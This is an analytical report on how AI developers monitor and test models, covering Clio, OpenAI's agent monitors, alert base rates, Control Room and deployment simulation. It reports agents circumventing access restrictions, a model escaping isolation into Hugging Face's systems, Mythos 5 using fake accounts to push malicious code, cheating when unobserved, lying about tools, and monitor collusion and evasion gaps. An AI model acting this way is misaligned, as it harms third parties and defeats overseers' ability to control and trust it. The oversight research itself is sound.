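Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, built a tool called Clio to learn how people use Claude without having staff read their conversations. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues described it in *Clio: Privacy-Preserving Insights into Real-World AI Use* (2024). It works in five steps:

1. Claude reads each conversation in a large sample and answers set questions about it, such as what the user wanted. Its instructions are to leave out names and other private details.
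2. Software turns each answer into an embedding and groups the answers whose embeddings are similar. Requests for help with a wedding speech and with a best man's toast would probably land in the same group.
3. Claude reads some of the answers in each group, along with similar ones from outside it for contrast, and writes a title and short description.
4. Clio discards any group with too few conversations or too few different users. Claude then checks the remaining descriptions for details that could identify somebody.
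5. Claude arranges the groups under broader headings, so that analysts can start with a general subject and move down to particular tasks.

Analysts using Clio see titles, descriptions and counts. To test it, the researchers generated almost 20,000 artificial conversations on known topics, and Clio reconstructed the mix of topics with 94% accuracy. This is good evidence that Clio can sort clear cases, though real conversations often shift between subjects.

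Tamkin and colleagues then ran Clio on a million conversations with Claude. Building web and mobile apps was the largest category, at just over 10%. Clio also exposed a network of accounts using Claude to write spam for search engines. No single conversation necessarily broke Anthropic's rules, so a classifier could have passed them all, but the similar prompts across many accounts revealed the network.

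Clio also helped the researchers find errors in Anthropic's classifiers. When they compared Clio's groups with the conversations that the classifiers had flagged, they found harmless conversations mistaken for violations, including questions about combat in the game Dungeons & Dragons. They also found harmful requests that the classifiers had missed because the user had asked for a translation.

The minimum group size protects privacy, but it also hides rare problems. If one conversation in 100,000 involves a certain kind of harm, a sample of a million will contain about ten. With a minimum of 100 conversations per group, those ten would disappear or end up in a larger group with a harmless title. This makes Clio much better at showing what thousands of people are doing than at finding one dangerous session.

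Its privacy protection also depends on who is using it. For enforcement, Anthropic lets a small number of authorised staff trace a suspicious group back to the accounts in it. The company needed this access to close the spam accounts, but it means users must rely on Anthropic's access rules as well as the software to protect their privacy.

### OpenAI's monitor for coding agents

An agent that can change files or run programs may do serious damage in a single session, so its developer needs to check sessions one by one. OpenAI's staff use coding agents that can enter some of the company's systems, read the code behind its safeguards and, in some cases, try to change that code. In March 2026 the company described how it monitors these agents, according to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026).

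The monitor was GPT-5.4 Thinking, one of OpenAI's most capable models at the time. Within 30 minutes of the end of a session, it read the whole trajectory, including the user's messages, the agent's private reasoning, and every tool call and result. It gave any suspicious behaviour a category and a severity level, and passed those cases to people for review.

Over five months, the monitor checked tens of millions of trajectories. No real session triggered the highest severity level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious cases such as coherent scheming. About 1,000 sessions triggered a moderate alert, and many of those came from staff who were testing the system. The monitor also flagged every incident employees had reported on their own, plus others nobody had reported.

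The most common fault was being too eager to finish a task. In one case, an agent was denied access to something and repeatedly tried to get around the restriction before finding an approach that respected it. OpenAI discovered that its standing instructions to the agent had encouraged this behavior and rewrote them. Similar incidents became less frequent but did not stop.

The rule of three would put the rate of highest-level alerts below about one in 7 million, given none in 20 million sessions. The rate of scheming itself could be higher, because the rule covers only what the monitor can detect. If the monitor catches one case in ten, the limit rises to about one in 700,000, and if a scheming model could always hide from it, the count gives no limit. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not yet measure with confidence how many cases the monitor missed in real traffic. The monitor performed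 perfectly in a separate test in which an agent tried to sabotage code, but OpenAI considered that test easier than real use in several respects.

Coverage was also less complete than it first appeared. OpenAI said that less than 0.1% of its internal coding traffic was unmonitored, mostly in unusual or local set-ups. *Agents could have slipped past the OpenAI monitoring system* (Constantin, 2026) reports later estimates by two non-profit research groups, METR and Redwood Research. They estimated that before 21 July the monitor could cover 99.2% of the traffic from internal Codex agents but only 75% to 94% of agent traffic from OpenAI's strongest models. The unmonitored sessions are unlikely to be a random sample, since people who build their own set-ups often do so for unusual work.

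### Can a model judge its own kind?

Critics of the March system objected that the monitor comes from the same family of models as the agents, which OpenAI monitors because it does not fully trust them. If such models began to scheme, the monitor might deliberately fail to report a copy of itself.

One of the researchers behind the monitor accepted that collusion was a concern, but replied that the most capable models were the best choice on balance because they understand complicated sessions better than weaker models do. OpenAI also checks each trajectory several times with different monitors, including older models. The researcher thought there was little sign of the long-term aims that would give a monitor a reason to protect an agent, since most of the misbehaviour OpenAI had seen came from agents trying too hard to complete the task.

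Using several monitors helps only if they make different mistakes. If two monitors each miss 10% of bad sessions and their mistakes are independent, together they will miss only 1%. If they miss the same sessions, together they will still miss 10%. Older and newer models from one company share much of their training material, so two of them used together would probably miss between 1% and 10%.

The researcher's reply is convincing for over-eager agents, because a monitor has no obvious reason to hide an agent's clumsy shortcut. It is weaker for scheming, which the highest severity level is meant to detect.

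Another critic pointed out that catching everything employees had reported was a low standard, since employees are most likely to notice obvious faults. The researcher answered that OpenAI's models seemed unable to control what they wrote in their reasoning, so a model that planned to evade the monitor would probably reveal its plan there first. That answer was reasonable in March, but by September OpenAI had found in its own tests that GPT-6 Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling its reasoning, so the company could no longer rely as heavily on models revealing their plans.

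### The long-running model of 2026

The model that OpenAI withdrew from its own staff in 2026 had already achieved an important result by disproving the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which concerns how often the same distance can occur between points on a flat surface. It did so by working on its own for very long periods, and this persistence also caused the trouble.

Earlier models usually stopped and went back to the user when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying. In one case, its user had told it to share its results only inside the company, but the task's public instructions called for publishing them. The model followed the public instructions and bypassed the restrictions that should have stopped it. In another case, it tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem it was supposed to solve itself.

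Simple arithmetic shows why shorter tests could have missed this. Suppose each attempt to get past a restriction has a 1% chance of success. A model that gives up after one attempt will succeed 1% of the time. For a model that makes 200 attempts, the chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

A restriction that had worked well for years could therefore fail against a new model that was more persistent than the old one but no more skilful.

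OpenAI turned these failures into new tests, trained the model to retain its instructions over long sessions, and added a monitor that tracks the model's sequence of actions as it unfolds. OpenAI also made it easier for users to see what the model had done and when the monitor had intervened.

Unlike the March monitor, the new one can pause a session before it ends. It then alerts the user, who can examine the record and let the model continue if the alarm was false. This keeps a person in charge, but that person also wants the task finished. After dozens of false alarms, some users will probably let the model continue without examining the record, much as Uber's operator in Tempe stopped watching the road.

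OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying some situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and staff judged all the missed ones to be minor. In one missed case, the model looked around other machines without a good reason after something it needed had disappeared.

This was encouraging but fairly weak evidence. The set of situations was small, and OpenAI had designed the safeguards after studying the same failures, just as Uber had studied the Tempe crash before simulating it. The model also did not always repeat its earlier behaviour, partly because of chance and partly because OpenAI could not reconstruct every situation exactly. Some of the improvement could therefore have come from the model repeating the failures less often, rather than from the safeguards catching them.

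The restored access was limited, and OpenAI set the first version of the safeguards to interrupt often, then adjusted them to reduce unnecessary interruptions. Each adjustment has to balance missed failures against false alarms, and when failures are rare, false alarms can easily overwhelm the people who read them.

### Why most alerts are false

Suppose a company's agents complete 10 million sessions, of which one in 100,000 is seriously bad. Its monitor catches 95% of the bad sessions and raises a false alarm on only 0.1% of the harmless ones. Very few medical tests are that accurate. These would be the results:

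| | Bad sessions | Harmless sessions | All sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 95 | 10,000 | 10,095 |
| No alert | 5 | 9,989,900 | 9,989,905 |
| All sessions | 100 | 9,999,900 | 10,000,000 |

Fewer than 1% of the alerts are correct. If a person needs ten minutes to check each one, the company will spend almost 1,700 hours finding 95 bad sessions. This is the base-rate problem, which also affected the sepsis alerts in American hospitals. Even the original Epic model did better, with 12% of its alerts correct, because sepsis is far more common than the bad sessions in this example.

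If r is the share of sessions that are bad, s the share of bad sessions that the monitor catches, and f the share of harmless sessions on which it raises a false alarm, then

share of alerts that are correct = r × s / (r × s + (1 − r) × f)

When bad sessions are very rare (a small r), the share of alerts that are correct depends almost entirely on the false alarm rate, f. If the monitor caught all 100 bad sessions instead of 95 but raised as many false alarms, only 1% of its alerts would be correct. If it still caught 95 but raised a tenth as many false alarms, almost 9% would be correct. For half of its alerts to be correct, it could raise a false alarm on no more than about one in 105,000 harmless sessions.

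OpenAI's March figures were much better than those in the example. Its monitor raised about 1,000 moderate alerts in at least 20 million sessions. Even if every alert had been false, the false-alarm rate would have been no more than 0.005%, a twentieth of the rate assumed in the example. Human reviewers can manage that many alerts. But the number of alerts isn't enough to judge a monitor, because one that misses a lot can also produce few alerts.

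### Checking alerts in stages

A second reviewer can remove most of the false alarms before a person sees them. Suppose a slower and more capable model rereads the 10,095 flagged sessions, confirms 90% of the bad ones and wrongly confirms 1% of the harmless ones. People would receive about 86 real cases and 100 false alarms, so 46% of the alerts would be correct. Reading them would take 31 hours instead of almost 1,700, but the company would miss about 14 bad sessions instead of five.

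Using two stages also saves computing power. If the second model uses 100 times as much per session as the first, running it on all 10 million sessions would take about 90 times as much computing power as running the first model on every session and the second only on the alerts.

The benefit depends on whether the second reviewer makes different mistakes from the first. If it makes the same mistakes and confirms 20% of the false alarms, people will receive about 2,000 false alarms, and only 4% of the alerts will be correct. The second stage should therefore have something the first did not, such as the rest of the trajectory, tools for checking what happened, or different training.

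OpenAI uses more than two stages. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) described a new monitoring system, and its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) set out the stages. The first stage uses activation probes, which are small classifiers that examine the numbers inside the model as it produces each piece of text. The probes need little extra computation because the model has to calculate those numbers anyway.

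When a probe flags something suspicious, a model reviews it. Serious concerns go to an investigating agent, then to a more thorough automated investigation and finally to people. The later stages examine how the monitored agent used its tools, any reasoning it wrote and the whole sequence of events. They look for unauthorised access, stolen data, destructive actions and attempts to defeat the safeguards.

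Measuring what such a system misses is harder than measuring its false alarms. In the example above, five bad sessions are among the almost 10 million that raised no alert. If staff checked 10,000 of these at random, they would have about a 0.5% chance of finding any of the five. They would therefore learn almost nothing about very rare failures from finding no bad sessions, although a check of that size could reveal a more common fault.

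The usual alternative is to plant known cases in the traffic. If staff add 200 recorded or simulated incidents and the monitor catches 190, they can estimate that it catches about 95% of such incidents (95% confidence interval roughly 91% to 98%). OpenAI uses recorded incidents, simulated attacks, audits of current traffic and red teaming. But like other tests, planted cases include only the kinds of failure that somebody has already seen or imagined.

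If developers train a model to avoid triggering a monitor, the model may stop misbehaving, or it may learn to misbehave in ways the monitor does not detect. The number of alerts would fall in either case. Keeping some monitors entirely separate from training makes it easier to tell which has happened.

### What monitoring costs

OpenAI estimated in August that its new monitoring system added roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it monitored. The increase varied considerably between kinds of work. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, a spokesperson said the cost came from internal research and would not be passed on to customers. The company did not disclose what share of its total computing was monitored. If half were monitored, the system would add about 10% to the total.

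Monitoring takes money and computing power, so companies are tempted to monitor only what they consider most dangerous. Before August, OpenAI concentrated on internal use of its best models and on its most important training runs, and did not monitor every run in which a model could use tools. In July, an unreleased research model under test broke out of its isolated environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that the company was not monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do.

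Choosing what to monitor based on expected risk is sensible when money is short, but it relies on the same forecasts that monitoring is supposed to check. Gaps in monitoring will therefore tend to occur where a developer has underestimated a model. OpenAI responded by requiring monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol could use tools during trial-and-error training or evaluations. For Astra, it extended this requirement to any use with tools.

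### Privacy

A monitor that reads everything an agent reads will see passwords, personal messages and confidential plans. OpenAI limits how much of this people see by showing them only the sessions that look problematic. The number of false alarms therefore affects privacy as well as cost. In the example above, reviewers would read 10,000 harmless sessions if they checked every alert from the first stage, but only 100 if they checked just the alerts that remained after the second.

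Employees who use a company's coding agent can expect their employer to supervise it. Members of the public may tell a chatbot about an illness or a divorce, and many would object to a stranger reading the conversation, even for safety reasons. Clio's approach suits them better because it shows analysts general patterns but not individual conversations. However, developers who want to stop a person who may be about to cause serious harm will still have to read some private conversations.

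Detailed logs create another risk, since anyone who steals them gets the most sensitive material from millions of sessions. Deleting them sooner reduces that risk but also limits how far back investigators can look. OpenAI, for example, needs stored records because it uses AI agents and people to investigate misuse after it happens, and compares several accounts to find patterns that no single session would reveal.

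### Use that nobody monitors

Some business customers, such as banks and hospitals, sign agreements that the developer will not store their requests or the model's replies. The developer can still run a classifier while handling each request and block what it catches. But the developer cannot later search those conversations for faults the classifier was not built to detect, or turn them into new tests.

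The customer could keep its own logs and check them for problems. If it doesn't, a gradual decline in answer quality may leave no record. Suppose a clinic's chatbot starts giving slightly worse advice after an update. The developer has no conversations to examine, the clinic has no records to compare, and each patient sees only one answer. A customer that doesn't want to keep transcripts could still record less sensitive measures, such as how often staff reject the chatbot's suggestions.

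Models that people download and run on their own machines are even harder to monitor, because the developer has to depend on users' reports, outside researchers and news of serious incidents.

Data from a monitored service is also a poor guide to misuse elsewhere. Someone who wants to misuse a model has good reason to choose one that nobody is watching, so a low rate of misuse on a company's own service may partly mean that the misuse has moved to other models. Strict monitoring can still be worthwhile, because the models a company keeps on its own servers are often the most capable, but the company should not assume that misuse of published models is equally rare.

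### The power to stop a model

Monitoring prevents harm only if somebody can act on an alert in time. For a single session, that may mean pausing the agent, and for a customer, closing an account. When the fault is in the model itself, the developer may have to restore an earlier version, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, or stop using the model until it understands the problem. OpenAI stopped some of its work on several occasions in 2026:

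| When | What had happened | What OpenAI stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Before 20 July | The long-running model misbehaved during internal use | Staff access to that model, later restored in limited form |
| July | A research model broke into Hugging Face's systems | Research runs in which leading models could run code or use tools with internet access; some resumed quickly and others were still paused in mid-August |
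| Summer, announced 18 August | The same incident, and early evidence of Astra's hacking ability | Some training of models intended for release, for two weeks; its largest planned run for longer |
| 20 September to 1 October | A model in training gained limited internet access | Training and evaluation of its most capable models |

The pauses, which OpenAI said hurt its research, are good evidence that the company was willing to interrupt valuable work. They came after the failures. In the July case, OpenAI had not been monitoring the model, so it had to reconstruct the events afterwards with help from the security firm CrowdStrike.

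In the September incident, the new monitoring system detected the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began to check it three minutes later, but staff stopped the job only after two and a half hours, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Under a rule OpenAI had set in August for its most urgent alerts, staff were expected to pause the activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false. If that rule applied here, staff took far too long to follow it.

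In November, OpenAI described a system for stopping research jobs quickly in OpenAI's *Control Room*. It keeps track of the jobs in which models are running on the company's research computers. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) explains how it stops one:

1. The monitor finds a problem and, depending on how serious it is, either alerts staff or asks for the job to be paused.
2. Control Room receives the job's identification number and marks the job as stopped.
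3. The next time the job asks the model for output, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission.
4. The software refuses the request, so the model produces nothing more for that job.

The model stops within 35 seconds of the order. The delay, which OpenAI is trying to remove, exists because the software stores permissions briefly instead of checking them at every request. The check happens where the model runs, so it works even if the researcher who wrote the job didn't include a way to stop it. If Control Room fails or is switched off or tampered with, the software refuses all requests that depend on it. A technical fault could therefore halt a lot of harmless research, but an agent could not keep itself running by disabling Control Room.

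Stopping agents quickly matters because they can work in large groups. OpenAI used about 10,000 of them on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics. If each took one action every ten seconds, together they would take 35,000 actions in 35 seconds and 9 million in two and a half hours. Even the faster stop leaves time for damage, and it cannot recall a message or restore a deleted file, so it has to be combined with limits on what the agents can reach.

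The 35 seconds also start only when a person or the monitor gives the order. In September, most of the delay came between the alert and that order. Letting the monitor pause a job automatically would remove that delay, but at the false-alarm rate in the earlier example, it would interrupt 10,000 harmless sessions for every 95 bad ones. A company can reasonably accept those interruptions when a pause lasts a few minutes, and ask for stronger evidence before cancelling weeks of training.

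Control Room covers all of OpenAI's research jobs with its most advanced models, and the company is extending it to other research. OpenAI has separate ways to take a model offline in its public services. It is harder to decide quickly to do so there, because hospitals, businesses and individuals may be relying on the model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, also from November, therefore changes the weight it gives to each safeguard as a model moves towards release. During research, the company relies mainly on isolation and monitoring. When staff begin to use the model for real work, it can reach the internet, internal messages and source code, so the model's own behaviour matters more. Before public release, outside testers also examine the most capable models, and after release OpenAI investigates misuse across accounts.

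Outsiders know about most of these incidents only because OpenAI described them. In September the company published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, along with six reports of unexpected or worrying behaviour from the previous six months. Any employee can propose an incident for publication, and an internal safety group decides when staff disagree. Other developers can learn from the failures OpenAI reports, but OpenAI chooses which ones to publish.

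## Tests built from real conversations, 2025 to 2026

Monitoring finds a fault only after someone has encountered it, so developers still want to know before release how a model will behave in use. Many of their tests have become less useful for this because recent models can often recognise when they are being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness.

A model that recognises a test may behave well only for that reason. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of the tasks it takes to be real and in none of those it recognises as tests. If it recognises a share k of the test tasks, testers will measure a rate of

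5% × (1 − k)

At k = 50% they would measure 2.5%, and at k = 96% only 0.2%, a twenty-fifth of the true rate. Both figures are worst cases, because a model can also notice a test without changing its behavior.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests leading models before release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. This doesn't mean the model was convinced it was being tested, but a tester could hardly assume that it took the scenarios for real work.

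Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI found more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, which already noticed many tests, sometimes without saying so. The two models scored similarly on most alignment tests. Mowshowitz expects such tests to become more misleading over time, and therefore takes an unchanged score as a sign that OpenAI is losing ground.

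### Four ways to measure awareness

Researchers can search a model's written reasoning for statements that it is in a test. Counting these statements gives a minimum, since a model may notice a test without writing that down. Recent models can also do more thinking without writing. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) describes AISI tests in which models solved maths problems without writing out any working. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, while earlier models managed only six-minute problems.

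Researchers can search more widely for "metagaming", meaning any reasoning about oversight, such as what a grader would like to see. They can also show the record of a session to a separate copy of the model and ask whether it comes from a test. This measures the model's ability to recognise tests, whether or not it would consider the question unprompted. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) examined both this ability and the tendency to consider the question unprompted, using scenarios in which models worked as research assistants at an AI company and could sabotage its safety research. A developer can also look inside the model for signs that it is treating a situation as a test.

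Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, applied the first three measures to OpenAI's GPT-5.2:

| Material | Classified as a test when asked | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Reasoning about oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT conversations | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Tests for scheming (secretly pursuing its own aims) | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
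| Tests for reward hacking (scoring well without doing the intended task) | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench, a coding benchmark | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |
| AIME, a mathematics competition | 99.9% | 0% | 1.5% |

When asked to identify tests, the model relied mostly on obvious features of the format, such as an exam-style question or a request to produce a file called solution.py. Many of the real conversations it mistook for tests came from users who were trying out its abilities or wanted help with schoolwork.

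The rates also depend heavily on how researchers measure awareness. On SWE-Bench, GPT-5.2's rate was 100% when the researchers asked it directly and zero when they searched its reasoning for mentions of an alignment test. Two models' rates are therefore comparable only if the researchers measured both in the same way.

### Noticing a test and acting on it

These three measures don't show whether the model would have behaved differently without the test, but Anthropic's fourth measure comes closer. Investigators examine the model's internal state in records of Anthropic's automated audits, and a judge scores each record from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the investigators could connect the model's awareness of a test to a specific choice it made.

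*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of the records, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But the score does not show in which direction awareness changes behaviour. A model that suspects a test might act more cautiously, or it might take a risk because it thinks nobody real can get hurt. As cheema points out, Anthropic published little or nothing about the size or direction of this effect in Mythos 5.2.

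An experiment can measure whether a model behaves differently when told it is being tested by changing only that cue. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) used a coding task with a tempting shortcut and added one line to the instructions, saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agents' behaviour. With that line, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 7% of runs instead of 34%, while the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%.

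The result is tentative, since it comes from a few days' work on a single task, which peralice chose because the same change had been the most revealing in earlier experiments. It is still good evidence that Fable 5.2's behaviour can depend on whether it believes it is being tested. The 34% may be too low an estimate for real work, because the model could have suspected a test in some of the runs that didn't include the extra line.

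On a wider set of similar bait tasks, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time, compared with about 30% for the next best model. This difference may overstate how much more honest Fable 5.2 is, because it also cheated on an ordinary benchmark task that had exploitable flaws, and peralice thought it lied and exaggerated about as often as the next best model.

A model can also make the opposite mistake and assume that real people are part of a test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that during an AISI security test in July 2026, the model used fake accounts to press a software developer who had nothing to do with the test to approve malicious code.

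Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the incident in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when the researchers asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Its stated belief that the targets were simulated therefore did little to excuse the attacks. The researchers advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model thinks the situation is simulated.

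Under that advice, bad behaviour in an obvious test still counts against a model, but good behaviour counts for much less. Apollo Research (2026) warns that a deceptive model could appear harmless in tests and behave differently in use. More capable models will probably be better at hiding that they have noticed a test. Anthropic and AISI already disagree, according to XenoSpectrum, over whether better training or awareness of the test explains why newer models behaved better than Mythos 5.

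### How deployment simulation works

Testers can make artificial scenarios more convincing, or they can start from material that is already real. OpenAI took the second approach in OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), published in June. Its method, deployment simulation, replays past conversations with a model that the company has not yet released:

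1. **Sample real conversations.** OpenAI picks users' messages at random from recent production traffic. It keeps each conversation up to and including the chosen message, which makes a "prefix", and deletes everything after it.
2. **Generate a new reply.** The unreleased model answers the last message in conditions as close as possible to those of the real product.
3. **Audit the replies.** An automated system searches them for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has yet listed.
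4. **Freeze the measures and forecast.** OpenAI adds any new fault to its list and fixes the instructions by which a grading model will recognise each one. The share of simulated replies with a fault is the forecast for real use.
5. **Check after release.** OpenAI applies the same measures to real conversations with the new model and compares the rates with the forecasts.

If a user asked GPT-5.2 to plan a holiday, received a plan and then asked what it would cost, OpenAI would keep those three messages and have GPT-5.4 answer the last one.

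This method resembles a shadow deployment on recorded inputs and shares its weakness with chatbots, because the simulation stops before the user can respond to the new model. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in early experiments but found no meaningful improvement in the forecasts. Testers can still find a false claim or a dangerous instruction in a single reply, but they are less likely to find harm that develops as a user and a model adapt to each other.

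The audit in step 3 could catch faults like the flattery in the GPT-4o update because the auditor does not need a ready-made test for each fault. It still has to recognise the fault in the replies, however. Steps 4 and 5 turn the evaluation into a forecast that can turn out to be wrong, and OpenAI cannot change a definition afterwards to make the forecast look better.

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 between August 2025 and March 2026. They used only conversations from users who allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve models, and software removed identifying details first. They excluded business accounts, temporary chats, API use and conversations with attached files, so the results may not apply to those uses.

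They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven concerned harmful content, such as harassment, help with violent crime or encouraging a user to depend on the chatbot. The other nine were mostly forms of dishonesty, such as inventing the results of a search or claiming to have finished a task.

### What the forecasts got right

The simplest question for a release decision is whether a fault will become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with OpenAI's "challenging prompts", real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave and that OpenAI uses in system cards and launch decisions. Across nine kinds of harmful content and three releases, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them, and the challenging prompts did so in seven.

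Flipping a coin for each case would get about seven of the 13 right, and would get 12 or more right only about once in 600 tries. The evidence is weaker than that figure suggests, because the cases come from only three releases and are not independent. Three of the baseline's six failures were ties, because the challenging prompts produced no extremist content from any of the models and so predicted no change. Among the 14 smaller changes, the simulation was right eight times and the challenging prompts nine.

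The simulation also forecast the rates themselves. Across 60 combinations of fault and release, the forecast and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, where 1 would mean a perfect straight line. The median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5. For a fault that occurs 10 times in 100,000 replies, that would mean forecasting 15 or about 7.

A correlation of 0.91 is limited evidence of a good forecast. Some faults are a hundred times as common as others and tend to stay common from one model to the next, so even a crude forecast will match the general pattern. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that assumes no change since GPT-5.2.

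### Where the forecasts failed

Williams and colleagues had predicted that the simulation would do better than the assumption of no change. It did not. They scored each GPT-5.4 forecast by how surprising it made the observed number of faults, which penalises confident errors heavily. The simulation did better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse, a difference that chance could easily explain. These are some of its best and worst forecasts:

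| Fault, per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Presenting invented facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

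The method worked best in the first row. Lying about tools became three times as common, and OpenAI could have known this before release. But the simulation also predicted that invented facts would become half as common, and they became more common instead. It also missed a large rise in replies that encouraged emotional reliance.

In the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation was more accurate than an assumption of no change in eight. In the other nine, it was more accurate in only three. This pattern favours the simulation because large changes matter most to a developer, but nobody knows before release which rates will change. A developer who sees a forecast of a large increase must still decide whether the model has got worse or the simulation is wrong.

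Williams and colleagues registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release. They then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, when the model was already in use, and first looked at the observed rates the next day. They therefore made the final forecasts without knowing the outcome, but too late for OpenAI to use them in deciding whether to release the model. After seeing the results, the researchers found and corrected two errors in their comparisons. They published the corrections even though these made both baselines look stronger against their own method, which is a reason to trust their account.

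### Calculator hacking

The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, a fault that OpenAI had discovered only a few months earlier. In calculator hacking, a model uses its web browser to do a calculation while behaving as though it had searched for information. If a user asks for a sourced figure, the answer may then appear to rest on research the model never did.

The behaviour appeared with GPT-5.1 and was the only significant new kind of misalignment that the researchers knew of in ChatGPT traffic from these releases. They later ran the audit on a simulation of GPT-5.1's deployment and found the behaviour, so OpenAI could have caught it before release with this method. This is limited evidence that the audit would catch other problems, because it involves a single, fairly common behaviour that the researchers already knew about.

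For GPT-5.4, the simulation forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the observed rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. A company relying on the forecast would have expected the rate to fall from GPT-5.2's 11, but it roughly tripled.

An audit of about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations found no further new kinds of misalignment. Williams and colleagues assumed that the audit would detect any new fault that appeared at least ten times. In a sample of that size, a fault affecting one reply in 35,000 would appear about 20 times and almost never fewer than ten, so they concluded that no new fault was more common than one in 35,000. The conclusion depends on the auditor recognising a strange new behaviour from ten examples, which is hard to verify.

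### Environment and prefixes

A forecast can be wrong because the simulated product differs from the real one, or because people bring different conversations to the new model. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. The model and the conversations were then right, so any remaining difference had to come from the simulated environment or from chance. They then compared this replay with one that used GPT-5.2's conversations, to find the effect of the prefixes:

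forecast ÷ observed rate = (replay of old conversations ÷ replay of new ones) × (replay of new conversations ÷ observed rate)

Suppose the real rate is 30 per 100,000, while replaying the new conversations gives 10 and replaying the old ones gives 15. The environment lowers the forecast by a factor of three, and using the old conversations raises it by a factor of 1.5. These errors partly cancel, so the forecast is half the real rate.

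In the GPT-5.4 study, the environment caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main cause was a difference between the software that generated the simulated replies and the software behind ChatGPT. They have since corrected this difference. Fixing such a fault is easier than predicting what users will ask in the future.

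Prefixes may still cause more trouble in future, because the four models were similar products used in similar ways. A model with a new tool or much greater ability could attract kinds of conversation missing from the old records. Even without a new model, the rates often varied more from week to week than between releases, although OpenAI was also changing ChatGPT's instructions during that time. Using only the latest conversations would probably help, and the researchers regretted sampling from a longer period.

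This comparison also cannot detect errors made by the graders. OpenAI uses the same grading model before and after release, so if it misses half of all false claims both times, the forecast will look accurate even though both rates are half what they should be. Detecting some categories of fault also depends on reading the model's reasoning. OpenAI acknowledges that it may fail to detect those faults if future models write down less of their reasoning or learn to disguise their intentions.

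### Can the model tell?

Replayed conversations should give a model fewer clues that it is in a test, because real users wrote the messages. When Williams and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to replay its own conversations, it classified 5.1% of the replays and 5.4% of the real conversations as tests. It mentioned an alignment test in 0.007% of the replays and reasoned about oversight in 0.076%. Both rates were slightly lower than in real use and far lower than in artificial alignment tests.

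This is strong evidence that the replays looked natural to GPT-5.2. It is weaker evidence that they would look natural when OpenAI used the method on a new model, which has to continue a conversation containing another model's replies. A very perceptive model might notice that those replies were not in its own style. Mythos 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are also much newer than GPT-5.2 and may notice clues that it missed.

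### Simulated tools for agents

An agent is harder to replay than a chatbot because its next step depends on files, programs and websites that may have changed. Letting an unreleased agent use the real ones would also be dangerous, since it could delete a file or leak a secret during the test. Mythos 5's attack on a real developer shows that agents can cause this kind of harm.

OpenAI therefore has another language model play the part of the tools. When the agent issues a command, this simulator writes the result that the command would probably have produced. Williams and colleagues gave it four kinds of help:

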